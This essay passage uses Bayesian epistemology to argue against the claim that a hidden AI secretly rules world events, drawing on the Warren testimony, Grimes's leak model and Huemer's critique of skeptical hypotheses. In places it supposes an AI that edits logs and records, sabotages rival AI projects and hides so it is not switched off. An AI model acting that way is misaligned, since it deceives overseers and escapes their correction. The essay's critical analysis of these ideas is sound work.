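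Mathematicians call this the law of total expectation. As the wiki entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, the balance covers the size of the changes as well as their direction. Rearranging the equation makes this visible:

[P(H | S) − P(H)] × P(S) = [P(H) − P(H | T)] × P(T)

Suppose someone's credence in hidden AI rule is 0.20, they think a search has a 0.95 probability of finding no trace of it, and they say that finding no trace would raise their credence to 0.21. For their expected credence to stay at 0.20, finding a trace would have to lower it to 0.01. Anyone who believes that the lack of traces shows the AI's skill should therefore be able to say, before a search, that finding the AI's payments or messages would almost destroy the belief. Few believers would say so, and most would presumably treat such a find as confirmation.

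People overlook the obligation because they see only one of the two outcomes. Friedrich Spee, a German priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described the pattern in 1631. Judges took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, and a virtuous life as proof too, because witches try to seem virtuous. They took fear in prison as a sign of guilt, and calm as a sign of the boldness typical of witches. Each inference could look reasonable to a judge with one frightened woman in front of him, but Spee had seen enough cases to notice that no behaviour would have helped her.

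### Earl Warren and the missing saboteurs

A more recent case dates from 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified in San Francisco before a congressional committee that was considering what to do about Japanese Americans. The question was whether they included a fifth column, a group that secretly works for the enemy from inside a country. Some people found it reassuring that there had been no sabotage. Warren called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", according to the text of his testimony in Digital History's *California Attorney General Earl Warren*. He thought the sabotage to come was timed, as the attack on Pearl Harbor had been, and that the calm was meant to lull Americans into a false sense of security.

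A federal commission later reviewed the decision to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In its report, which is on the National Park Service website, the commission noted that the government had conceded at every point that it had no evidence of sabotage, espionage or fifth column activity by people of Japanese descent there in February 1942. General John DeWitt, the army commander in the region, acknowledged the lack of sabotage when he recommended the removals but, like Warren, took it as a sign that sabotage was coming. The government then forced about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, from their homes.

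Yudkowsky takes the example from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and applies the likelihood ratio to it. A fifth column might well hold back for a while, but sabotage is even less likely without one. The calm was therefore more probable if there was no fifth column, and Warren should have become less suspicious. By the rule of balance, a person who finds calm alarming ought to find an explosion at a shipyard reassuring. As a commenter under the essay remarks, nobody would have taken an explosion that way; it would have been one more reason to lock people up.

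Other commenters defend Warren by distinguishing between no planned sabotage, scattered sabotage by individuals, and a disciplined organisation waiting for an invasion. Calm is evidence against scattered saboteurs but not against a disciplined organisation. This is correct, and it may be what Warren meant, since he assumed in his testimony that sabotage would come and drew a conclusion about its timing. But calm is also more likely if there are no saboteurs than if there are scattered ones. It therefore weakened the suspicion as a whole, even though a disciplined fifth column made up a larger share of what remained. The committee needed to know whether there was a fifth column, and the calm was evidence against one.

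Warren's confidence must then have come from somewhere else. According to a biographical essay on the history site Bunk, he was already warning in the spring of 1941 that hostile powers were attempting fifth column activities in the United States. The essay also describes his stereotyped views of Asian people. Another commenter suggests that officials had secret information about Japanese spies. If Warren knew of any, it gave him a reason for suspicion, but that reason would have been just as strong if saboteurs had already struck, so the absence of sabotage added nothing to it.

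### A careless AI and a perfect concealer

The same division works for hidden AI rule, and we can follow each part using arbitrary numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose someone begins with a credence of 1 percent in hidden AI rule. They assign 0.7 percentage points to a careless AI, which has only a 0.2 probability of escaping a thorough search, and 0.3 to a perfect concealer, which always escapes. If there is no hidden AI, the search has a 0.9 probability of finding nothing suspicious, because one search in ten produces a false alarm, such as a payment that looks suspicious until somebody finds the invoice. Now suppose the search finds nothing suspicious.

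| Possibility | Credence before | Probability of silence | Product | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless AI | 0.7% | 0.2 | 0.14% | 0.16% |
| Perfect concealer | 0.3% | 1 | 0.30% | 0.34% |
| No hidden AI | 99% | 0.9 | 89.10% | 99.51% |

The products add up to 89.54 percent, which is the overall probability of silence, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. Credence in hidden AI rule falls from 1 percent to about 0.49 percent. The perfect concealer's share of that total rises from 30 percent to about 68 percent, so most of the remaining probability belongs to a version of the claim that no search of this kind can make less likely. If a second, independent search also found nothing, the total would fall only to about 0.41 percent, and the concealer would make up more than 90 percent of it.

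This may be why people arguing about hidden AI keep repeating the same points. Critics notice that the claim has become less probable, while believers notice that the remaining version is one in which the AI hides perfectly, and feel that they understand the claim better than before. Someone who used to suspect a careless AI and now talks only about one that hides perfectly has not necessarily made a mistake, provided that their total credence has fallen. But it would be a mistake to keep the original 1 percent and assign all of it to the perfectly hidden AI, because that would more than triple the starting credence in that possibility on the basis of a search that found nothing.

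In the example, credence in the concealer rose slightly, from 0.3 to 0.34 percent, because I assumed that the concealer also prevents false alarms, which is a stranger power than hiding.

If an AI hid only its own activity, innocent payments would still look suspicious as often as before. Finding nothing suspicious would then be about as likely with such an AI as with no hidden AI, so it would not favour either possibility.

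A believer could avoid this fall in probability by starting with more credence in the concealer. With these numbers, silence supports hidden AI rule if the concealer version accounts for more than seven eighths of the claim's initial probability. The support is tiny because the probability of silence if the claim is true cannot exceed 1. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 / P(S | not H), which here is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. Someone who started with 1 percent credence in hidden AI rule, all of it in the perfect concealer, would move only to 1.11 percent, and would have to give up the belief entirely if the search found a trace.

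Silence is good evidence of a secret when it would be surprising without one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, which physicists had published eagerly since 1939. He concluded that the two countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. That silence would have been very surprising without a secret programme, so it could be strong evidence of one. A lack of traces of a ruling AI is what nearly everybody would expect if no such AI existed, so it cannot support the claim in the same way.

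### What it costs to protect a core belief

A believer who gets an unwelcome result can also keep the claim and blame a side assumption, as the Duhem–Quine thesis allows. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens worked out how to divide the blame between the two. *How to never be wrong* (2018), by the psychologist Samuel Gershman, uses Strevens's result to argue that people who keep a belief after contrary evidence may be reasoning correctly.

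Let h be the core belief and a the side assumption, and suppose that the evidence d shows only that they are not both true. The credence in h after the evidence is then the probability that h is true and a is false, divided by the probability that they are not both true:

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

The result is simpler when stated in odds. The evidence multiplies the odds of the core belief h by 1 − P(a | h), so those odds fall in proportion to how probable the believer thought the side assumption a was, given h.

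Suppose two people disagree about whether a hidden AI is moving money through a certain bank. The believer's credence is 0.95 and the doubter's is 0.01. Both also have a credence of 0.9 that an audit could detect such an AI, and they initially treat this as independent of whether the AI exists. The audit finds nothing. The believer's credence in the AI falls to about 0.66, while their trust in the audit falls from 0.9 to 0.31, so they now think the audit probably couldn't have detected the AI. The doubter, applying the same rule to the same report, ends with a credence of about 0.001 in the AI and trusts the audit almost exactly as much as before.

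Gershman sees a similar pattern in a 1979 experiment. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Each group became more confident of its original view. Later modelling showed that this could be rational for readers who already suspected researchers of bias, though psychologists had long taken it as a sign of irrationality. Gershman leaves open whether people actually reason this well.

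Unless the believer is already certain of h or gives the side assumption no credence, the core belief loses some probability each time it is protected in this way. *Bayesian Belief Protection* (Poth and Dolega, 2022) applies Strevens's analysis to conspiracy theories and stresses that a belief that needs rescuing again and again must eventually fall. The believer in the bank AI began at odds of 19 to 1. If a different and independent check, which the believer trusted just as much, also found nothing, the odds would drop to about 0.19 to 1, a credence of 0.16. Someone whose credence is still 0.95 after both checks cannot have trusted them to begin with.

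The believer's lower opinion of the auditors also applies when they report something welcome, which is how the distrust that worried Keeley begins to spread. The formula also favors the believer, because it treats a clean report as certain whenever the audit is unreliable, when a bad audit could just as well have produced a false alarm. To make the clean report certain, the believer needs a more specific assumption, for example that the AI rewrote the books before the auditors arrived, and that assumption has to be probable in its own right. Gershman uses "ad hoc" as a label for assumptions like this, which fit the evidence very well but had a low probability beforehand.

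How far the odds of the core belief fall depends on P(a | h), the trust a source would deserve if the belief were true. The White House's denials did little to weaken suspicions about Watergate because Nixon's staff would have denied a conspiracy even if they were part of one. For the same reason, a clean log kept by a suspected AI is weaker evidence against the core belief than another company's electricity bill. In the total version, P(a | h) is zero for every source, so no result can lower the odds.

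### Glorious and desperate rescues

Strevens called some rescues "glorious" and others "desperate". A rescue is glorious if the core belief deserved protection and the side assumption was wrong. The standard example is the discovery of Neptune. Newton's theory had succeeded so often by the 1840s that it made sense to doubt the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. In a desperate rescue, people keep the core belief and reject a side assumption that had much better support.

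Poth and Dolega count Watergate as a glorious rescue, since the White House tapes later confirmed the suspected cover-up. Their example of a desperate rescue is the theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. There is no evidence for this theory, and a photograph of Gates being vaccinated counts against it. Believers can reply that Gates bribed a nurse to inject salt water, but this means doubting health workers, who have a far better record, to protect a theory that has never had any success.

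Hindsight makes these labels look more useful than they are. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two people who calculated where Neptune should be, also proposed a planet called Vulcan to account for Mercury's orbit. Gershman recounts that several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan and that Le Verrier died convinced it existed. Neptune's discovery had improved the record of Newton's theory, so proposing another unseen planet to rescue the theory was at least as reasonable as it had been the first time. The proposal was rational given the probabilities at the time, even though it turned out to be wrong.

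The Bayesian defence of stubborn beliefs is weakest in explaining where those probabilities come from. A person can start with a credence of 0.95 in almost any story and still follow every rule correctly. Poth and Dolega accept this and propose that people set their starting credences by how well a belief or source has done in the past. By that standard, dismissing virologists, auditors and reporters all together to protect the belief that a hidden AI rules the world is desperate, because that belief has no record of successful predictions to set against theirs.

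Some rescues may also appeal to people for reasons unrelated to their record. Gershman cites a 2006 experiment in which Laura Schulz and Jessica Sommerville showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time. The children tended to attribute the failures to something hidden blocking the cause rather than to chance. Adults also seem to prefer causes that work every time. Someone with this preference may find it more satisfying to believe that an AI is hiding its control than that auditors find nothing because there is nothing to find and events go wrong for many unconnected reasons. Poth and Dolega warn that side assumptions made to fit past events exactly tend to predict new ones poorly, much as a curve drawn through every point on a graph often misses the next point.

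The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects to this approach because dividing blame according to what people already believe does not find out which assumption is false. Scientists often do find out, by testing the side assumptions separately. An example is a dispute from the 1920s, which Gershman also describes. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen that indicated charged particles, but Ernest Rutherford's assistants, in a similar experiment, did not. When James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford, had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen when no particles could reach it, they reported just as many flashes.

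Investigators could test an audit by hiding a harmless unauthorised program on a bank's computers and seeing whether the auditors find it. If the auditors found nineteen out of twenty such programs, a believer could no longer dismiss a clean audit by saying that auditors usually miss hidden programs. The believer could still say that a real AI would hide better than a planted program, but would then have to argue separately that the AI is that capable.

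## Whether a superhuman conspirator escapes the usual objections

The most familiar objection to vast conspiracies is that somebody would have slipped up or talked by now. A believer who says that a real AI would hide better than a planted program also has an answer to this objection. Those who worked it out in detail were all thinking of human conspirators. Parts of it apply equally to an AI, but the best-known part hardly applies at all.

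### Plans that go wrong

Besides demanding falsifiability, Karl Popper attacked what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that some powerful group planned whatever happens in society. He accepted that people often conspire, but thought they seldom get what they want, because other people and institutions react in ways nobody foresaw.

The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Popper Revisited* (1995), replies that Popper refuted a theory nobody holds. Even politicians who see plots everywhere try to stop them, so they must believe that plots can fail. Failed plots can also change history, as when hardline communists tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 and their failure hastened the end of the state they wanted to save. Other plots succeed. In 1688 a group of English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade, leading officers of King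 James II arranged to desert, and William took the throne. So even if most plots fail, that is no reason to doubt that a particular plot took place.

Popper's argument is stronger against hidden AI rule, because the broad and total versions come close to the theory that Pigden thought nobody held. They require the AI's plots to succeed. A cleverer planner would foresee more than people do, but the course of a war can depend on things that no computer has on record, such as how a tired general will take bad news. A believer could answer that the AI can correct events as they unfold, just as a driver can steer without foreseeing every bend. This is a good answer to Popper, but it makes hiding harder, because the AI would have to keep sending messages, moving money and influencing people, and any of these actions may leave a trace.

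### Traces, and plots that have to grow

Boudry's case against large conspiracies rests on such traces. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that a single event usually has many separate effects, any few of which are enough to work out what happened. Another philosopher, Carol Cleland, uses this to explain why the perfect crime is so difficult. A criminal who wipes away fingerprints may still leave footprints, and has to remove each of those separately. A conspiracy, in which several people plan and act over months, should leave far more traces than a burglary.

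The attacks of 11 September 2001 are Boudry's main example. Before the attacks, the CIA and the FBI together had enough information to work out al-Qaeda's plan. By the evening of the attacks, the director of the CIA could tell the president who was responsible. The rival theory is that people inside the government demolished the Twin Towers, which would have taken dozens or hundreds of people weeks to prepare. Thousands of motivated believers have looked for evidence of this but found no document, phone record or confession.

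The same example shows that traces are useless until somebody puts them together. Al-Qaeda's plot succeeded even though the evidence was in CIA and FBI files, because the two agencies were competing, held back information and had too much of it to sift. An AI that did a little in each of several companies might also escape notice, because each company would see only one odd invoice. This makes the narrow version of hidden AI rule easier to believe, but it does little to support the claim that AI secretly controls wars and elections, because far more people investigate those.

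Boudry argues that, as an investigation goes on, believers must either give some weight to evidence against a conspiracy or expand the conspiracy to explain that evidence away. A plot to have Lee Harvey Oswald shoot President John F. Kennedy might need only a few people. But the official commission, led by Earl Warren, concluded that Oswald acted alone. If the commission hid the truth, the plot was larger than it first seemed and should have left more traces, so somebody must be hiding those as well. With each round the conspirators become more numerous and more capable. Boudry's rule of thumb is to reject a conspiracy hypothesis once the only way to save it is to make the conspirators "preternaturally intelligent and powerful". Boudry adds that missing evidence counts more heavily against a conspiracy in open societies, where informants and journalists risk less than they would under a dictatorship.

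An AI could get around some of these objections. Cleland's criminal has to remove each footprint separately, whereas a program in full control of a server can alter a thousand records at once. But it cannot use that server to change a backup stored elsewhere, a printed statement or the memory of the person who read it. The AI also would not have to recruit investigators, as human plotters would, but it would have to break into the systems they use, some of which belong to agencies whose staff look for intruders all day. To explain each failed investigation, a believer then has to assume another break-in instead of another conspirator, and somebody might notice any one of those break-ins.

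### How long people keep a secret

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on the idea that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that a single leak by an insider, whether deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose a plot, and leaves out discovery by outsiders. Let N be the number of conspirators, p the probability that any one of them leaks in a given year, and t the number of years. If N stays the same, then:

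φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Here φ is the probability that at least one person leaks in a year, which serves as the model's yearly rate of exposure, and L is the probability that the plot has been exposed by time t.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each was revealed. The first was the mass surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and left them untreated even after penicillin was known to cure it. The third was misconduct in the FBI's crime laboratory, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed.

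| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, to be generous to the conspirators. For the theory that NASA faked the Moon landings, he counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965. With these numbers, φ is about 0.81, and the probability of exposure reaches 95 percent after 3.68 years.

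In the formula, φ is a probability and so cannot be greater than 1. L therefore cannot reach 95 percent in much less than three years, and would take about that long even if everybody on Earth knew the secret.

Grimes also considered plots whose members die or disappear, and here he made a mistake. One graph started with 5,000 conspirators and halved their number every ten years. The probability that the secret had come out rose to 12 percent after 14 years and then fell, although, as Robbins (2017) points out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, nobody can make an exposed conspiracy secret again. A reader had already spotted the flaw three days after publication and described it in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. The formula had treated each year's remaining conspirators as if there had never been more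 of them. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published that March, adds up the changing risk over time instead:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

The curve in the example now climbs and levels off at about 30 percent. The results for a fixed number of conspirators, including the 3.68 years, did not change. Grimes used the corrected formula again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

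A more damaging objection is that the model counts everyone in an organisation as a conspirator. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, sees no reason why all 411,000 NASA workers would have known about a hoax, and suggests that perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed it. The model cannot settle the matter, because its results depend too much on its inputs. For 300 people, the probability of exposure within fifty years is about 6 percent at the lowest rate and about 97 percent at the rate from the FBI case.

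Robbins makes the same complaint about the NSA figure, which includes everyone from the director to the janitors. But the two errors partly cancel. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about the programme, each of them was about a hundred times as likely to leak as Grimes estimated. If the same share of NASA's workers, 4,110 people, had known about a hoax, the secret would have come out as quickly as Grimes calculated. The errors cancel fully only if the two shares are the same, and nobody knows what share a Moon hoax would have needed.

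Hagen also objects that the three cases are all secrets that came out, so we cannot learn from them how many never did. A leak is often not enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Snowden produced documents. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, yet Peter Buxtun had to try repeatedly before he exposed the study in 1972, and newspapers ignored an editorial that another group of critics sent them.

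The Tuskegee study began in 1932, and Hagen thinks Grimes should have counted all forty years, since officials deceived the men from the start. Doing so only raises the Moon-landing result to about four and a half years. But it also means that 6,700 people, by Grimes's count, kept a secret of sorts for four decades. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". By his formula and lowest rate, however, 1,000 people have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 170 years. His conclusion is reasonable for hundreds of thousands of people who all know the truth, but the model does not support it for a thousand.

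### Five accomplices, then none

Suppose that a hidden AI has five human accomplices who know what it is doing. At the lowest rate, the probability that one of them gives it away within ten years is about 0.02 percent, and it would take about 34,000 years to reach 50 percent. At the FBI rate, the ten-year probability is only about 1.2 percent. If the AI has no accomplices, N and φ are both 0, so the probability of exposure stays at zero.

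An auditor who finds a strange payment, or an engineer who finds a program that should not be there, could still discover such an AI. Grimes's formula gives a zero chance of exposure because it counts only leaks by insiders, and here there are no insiders. Grimes himself notes that if insiders never leaked, only analysis from outside could expose a plot. "Somebody would have talked" is therefore a very weak objection to an AI with few or no accomplices, and critics have to rely on the traces it would leave.

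Counting the AI's copies as conspirators instead would require an estimate of how often a copy would reveal the secret, and there is no record of exposed AI plots from which to make one. The formula also assumes that each conspirator leaks or keeps quiet independently of the others, which is more realistic for people than for copies of one model. Copies with the same training tend to behave alike in the same circumstances, so if one would keep the secret, thousands probably would. But an unexpected question that led one copy to reveal it might work on all of them. Investigators who obtained a copy could also ask it thousands of variations of the question, resetting it each time, whereas a human suspect would remember the earlier interviews.

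The incentives of human accomplices matter as well as their number. Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that we have grounds to suspect a theory when it describes a defectible conspiracy that nobody has revealed. A bank manager who could prove that an AI was secretly running world events would become world-famous, although fear of what the AI might do could outweigh that incentive. People who help unknowingly have no reason to keep quiet, so a technician who mentions an unexplained server to a colleague could start an inquiry that exposes the plot.

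### What an AI would still need

Even without human conspirators, an AI needs chips and electricity. If it takes computing power from somebody else, the owner's work may slow down, and if it rents some, it needs an account and money. To change a war or an election, it also needs people who will act on its messages, and those people may keep the messages.

These needs probably grow with the scale of the plot. A program that diverts a few payments could be small and mostly idle. An AI that steers governments would have to follow events in many countries, predict how thousands of people will respond and step in again when it is wrong. It would probably need to be a much larger system, which would be harder to hide.

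The claim also requires an AI that almost never makes a mistake. The leak model applies to actions as well as people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI carries out 10,000 secret actions a year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving evidence that an investigator finds and recognises. The probability of exposure within ten years is then about 63 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, the AI would have to be a hundred times more careful, so that only about one action in ten million led to exposure. It could also reach 1 percent with no extra care by carrying out only 100 secret actions a year. The risk of exposure therefore depends heavily on how much the AI tries to control, and this objection is much weaker against the narrow version of the claim than against the broad one.

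Rivals also make exposure more likely. Hagen is critical of most arguments from the size of a plot, but gives considerable weight to the sociologist Ted Goertzel's point that Soviet astronomers tracked the Moon missions. The Soviet Union would have had a strong motive to expose a fake. Similarly, governments that distrust one another and companies that compete to build AI would gain a great deal by showing that somebody else's system was out of control. They can also use AI to look for it. A hidden AI cleverer than every human investigator could still be caught if some investigators had systems nearly as capable. Several companies are openly building more capable systems, so a believer who says that the first superhuman AI quietly prevents any other from becoming a threat must also suppose that it is sabotaging all of these projects without the engineers noticing.

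### Whether superhuman ability can be assumed

Believers can still reply that all this underestimates a mind far better than ours. Boudry recognises that the problem arises even with human plots. We hear only about conspiracies that somebody exposed, so arguing from their failures may beg the question by assuming that nobody can hide a large plot perfectly.

There is a fairly good answer to the claim that human conspirators were skilled enough to stay hidden. The US intelligence agencies and the Soviet secret police had money, training and legal powers that few plotters could match, and Boudry notes that both failed to keep some very embarrassing secrets. Another group of people may have done better, but anyone who claims this needs some evidence of the group's skill.

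The answer works less well against an AI, because the agencies' record is evidence about human ability. Many researchers expect AI to surpass people at nearly everything, for reasons such as the rapid improvement of existing systems, which are unrelated to explaining away a failed search. AI already does better than most experts at some kinds of mathematics. Rejecting hidden AI rule merely because it needs a superhuman conspirator assumes that there isn't one, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. If Boudry's rule means that nobody should ever believe in such a conspirator, it does beg the question here.

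But Boudry's rule still holds for a superhuman conspirator if we ask what reason there is to think it has the supposed ability. Suppose auditors find nothing in a bank's logs, and a believer replies that an AI edited them. That is reasonable to check, because AI systems have edited logs elsewhere. Suppose the auditors then compare the bank's books with paper statements, other banks' books and what customers remember, and again find nothing. If the believer now says that the AI altered all of those too, the only reason to think any AI can do this is that the auditors found nothing, and the rule forbids saving a hypothesis that way.

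A good reason to expect superhuman AI in a few years is not a reason to think that one existed in 2020, when the forum user wondered whether an AI had created the pandemic. Skill at one task also doesn't establish skill at another. A system may prove theorems that mathematicians cannot and still be poor at deceiving virologists in forty countries, where it cannot check its work before anyone sees it. Finally, a claim cannot be more probable than the existence of the ability it requires. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI exists that could steer world events unseen must give hidden AI rule in its broad version no higher a probability, and should give it a lower one, since an AI with the ability might not use it.

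Investigators can tell the two kinds of ability apart by asking believers, before a search, which records they think the AI could alter and why. An estimate of the AI's ability that is based on tests of real systems will sometimes go down, for example when a new model turns out to be bad at hiding what it does. If the estimate goes up every time investigators find nothing, believers are inventing the ability to protect their claim. Benjamin Fulford's sentient bank computers are an extreme case, because anyone who says they have hidden their activity since 2014 credits them with a skill that no known system had then.

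## If the AI controlled all the evidence

A believer who keeps expanding the list of records that a hidden AI can alter ends up claiming that it controls all the evidence, and checking more records is then pointless. Philosophers call claims of this kind skeptical hypotheses. If one were true, most of our beliefs in some area would be false, but everything would look as it does now.

René Descartes gave the classic example in 1641, when he imagined a powerful and cunning demon that deceives him about the whole physical world. In the modern version, scientists keep a brain alive in a vat and use a computer to give it the experiences of an ordinary life. The total version of hidden AI rule is more modest, because under it tables, weather and other people are real, and only our beliefs about public events and who directs them are mostly false. But if the AI controls everything by which people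 could find out, it also controls what they see when they walk past a power station or a polling place, and so it differs little from the computer attached to the vat.

### The skeptic's argument

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, sets out the case for doubt in eight steps, of which the first five are premises:

1. We are justified in believing that we perceive a real world only if we are justified in rejecting the hypothesis that we are brains in vats.
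2. We are justified in rejecting it only if we have a reason that does not depend on experience, or if our experiences are evidence against it.
3. We have no reason to reject it that does not depend on experience.
4. The vat hypothesis predicts that our experiences would be just as they are.
5. If a hypothesis predicts an observation, that observation is not evidence against it.
6. So our experiences are not evidence against the vat hypothesis.
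7. So we are not justified in rejecting it.
8. So we are not justified in believing that we perceive a real world.

The argument seems to work just as well if we replace the real world with "people are in charge of public events" and the vat with the total version. It would then show that nobody is justified in believing that people are in charge, but not that an AI is. A convinced believer in the total version would be no more justified than a convinced critic.

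Huemer accepts that the vat hypothesis, like nearly everything, has some probability above zero, but he thinks the argument fails. Whether it fails at step 3 or step 4 depends on how much detail the hypothesis contains.

### Why a theory that fits everything is improbable

Suppose the hypothesis is only that a computer is stimulating a brain in a vat, without specifying which experiences it produces. The computer could produce any experiences, and very few of them would make sense. To illustrate this, Huemer had a program generate 200 images by randomly colouring a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, and all of them looked like static. Nearly all the sequences of experience a brain could have would be just as meaningless. Ours are full of lasting objects, so step 4 is false on this reading.

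A skeptic can reply that scientists are unlikely to stimulate a brain at random, so we should consider what they might want and how skilled they might be. Huemer thinks this approach is better but leads to a similar result. The scientists might want to give the brain constant pleasure, a funny life or nothing but the sensation of purple. Few possible aims would require simulating a rather dull life in the early twenty-first century. The scientists would also need nearly perfect equipment and a vast program with no visible bugs.

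The skeptic can build all this into the hypothesis, so that flawless scientists have chosen to simulate exactly the life we have. Our experiences are then certain if the hypothesis is true. But this longer hypothesis is true only if there is a vat and the scientists also made that choice. With V for the vat and E for our experiences:

P(V and E) = P(V) × P(E | V)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V has a prior of 0.01 and gives our experiences a probability of 0.001. The longer hypothesis gives them a probability of 1, but its prior is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the evidence gives 0.00001 for both hypotheses, so the longer one doesn't help the skeptic. This time step 3 is false, because a very low prior is a reason to reject a hypothesis before considering any experience.

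Huemer compares the brain-in-a-vat idea with the idea that God pushes the planets around and chooses the paths that Newton's theory predicts. God could have chosen any other paths, or kept to these until one New Year's Day and then changed them, so the God idea gives the actual paths almost no probability.

One objection is that the real world could also have contained almost anything. Huemer answers that the ordinary view can predict coherent experiences if we assume lasting objects that obey laws. The vat hypothesis already includes such objects (the brain, the vat and the computer) but still does not predict that the brain's experiences will be coherent.

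The economist Bryan Caplan asked why we could not compare the real-world hypothesis with the hypothesis that we live in a simulation of the real world, since both would predict the same experiences. Huemer replies in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* that an assumption chosen to make the simulation hypothesis fit lowers that hypothesis's prior probability by at least as much as it improves the fit. Here the assumption is that the scientists running the simulation chose to imitate the real world, out of everything they could have programmed, and then made no mistakes. The ordinary view needs much less added to it to fit equally well, because a real world would look real without anyone choosing that. If our lives turned out to be as enjoyable as possible, or as beautiful as possible for an audience, Huemer would count that as some evidence that we are brains in vats.

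The weakest part of this reply is how it counts possibilities. Huemer treats possibilities as equally probable when nothing favours one over another, and the result can depend on how we divide them up. If a car covers 100 miles in between one and two hours, the probability that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if all durations are equally probable, but 2/3 if all speeds are. Huemer prefers to count speeds because speed explains duration, and to count the scientists' aims and skills for the same reason. But nobody has a complete list of possible aims, so although the reply gives good grounds for thinking that the probability is low, it doesn't establish how low.

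### A deceiver with a reason to make the world look normal

Huemer's scientists have no particular reason to imitate ordinary life, but a hidden AI might. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to achieve it if people didn't know it existed and try to switch it off. The believer can therefore assume a motive to look normal much more plausibly than the skeptic can assume scientists who want to simulate dull lives. The AI also doesn't have to invent the weather or the furniture, so the total version can predict coherent experiences about as well as the ordinary view does, and the reply loses much of its force.

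An AI may want the world to look normal and still be unable to manage it. The claim that an AI controls all the evidence requires one that never lets a bank statement, satellite photograph or witness contradict another in a way that people notice. Very few of the skill levels an AI could have would be enough for this, so assuming that it has one of them lowers the claim's prior probability, just as assuming flawless programmers does.

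An AI's motive to hide also weakens as its ability to hide grows. It has most reason to hide while people can still stop it. If it controlled every newspaper, instrument and witness, it would have little to fear from people. It might keep hiding because that was less trouble than a fight, but a believer cannot simply assume that it would.

The world also doesn't look quite as such an AI would presumably want it to. An AI that controlled the news and wanted nobody to look for it would have had good reason to suppress the 2026 stories about deceptive AI systems. A believer can call those stories a double bluff, but that adds another assumption, which lowers the claim's prior probability.

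Even if all these assumptions were granted, a normal-looking world would be almost no evidence that an AI secretly controls events, just as silence barely supports the claim that someone is hiding something perfectly.

A believer could do better by describing an AI whose aims would lead us to expect the events we see and few others. Huemer would call that a serious theory, however strange it was. Copernicus's theory contradicted the appearance that the sun moves around the earth, but it explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. If they never did, that would have been evidence against it.

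### Rival hidden rulers

Nothing so far shows that the hidden ruler has to be an AI. Boudry describes a method for making a conspiracy theory about any event, and it works equally well for any culprit. The theorist calls the accepted account a cover story or, if that account already includes a plot, says that the exposed plotters were a front for somebody else. The theorist then points to gaps in the account, which are easy to find because no historical account is complete, and blames somebody who benefited. If there is no incriminating evidence, the theorist says that the culprit hid it. The theorist also says that any evidence of innocence was planted by the culprit, and that anyone who objects is the culprit's agent or dupe. People have even done this with Watergate, claiming that Nixon was innocent and that his enemies staged the affair.

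When many people follow the recipe, they can end up blaming different culprits, as they have for the assassination of President Kennedy. In a 2013 Gallup poll that Boudry cites, 61 percent of Americans thought that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone. Thirteen percent named the Mafia, 13 percent the federal government, 7 percent the CIA, and 5 percent Cuba and Fidel Castro. If each of these could have hidden its own part and planted evidence against the others, no discovery will settle who was responsible. In Watergate, a real conspiracy, separate lines of evidence led to the same people.

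If an AI could control all the evidence, so could aliens, a secret society, or a second AI that wants people to suspect the first. If these hypotheses all make what we observe equally probable, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and evidence cannot change which is more probable. Someone who gives a 1 percent probability to a hidden ruler controlling all the evidence must divide that 1 percent among all the candidates, including those nobody has thought of.

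We still have grounds for preferring the ordinary view to any of these stories. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, traces denials of this kind to the assumption that whatever is logically possible is also reasonable to believe. He counters it by quoting Pierre Duhem, who held that some opinions are perfectly unreasonable even though they involve no contradiction. An observation can fit a hypothesis without supporting it, as the creak on the stairs fitted the story about the mice.

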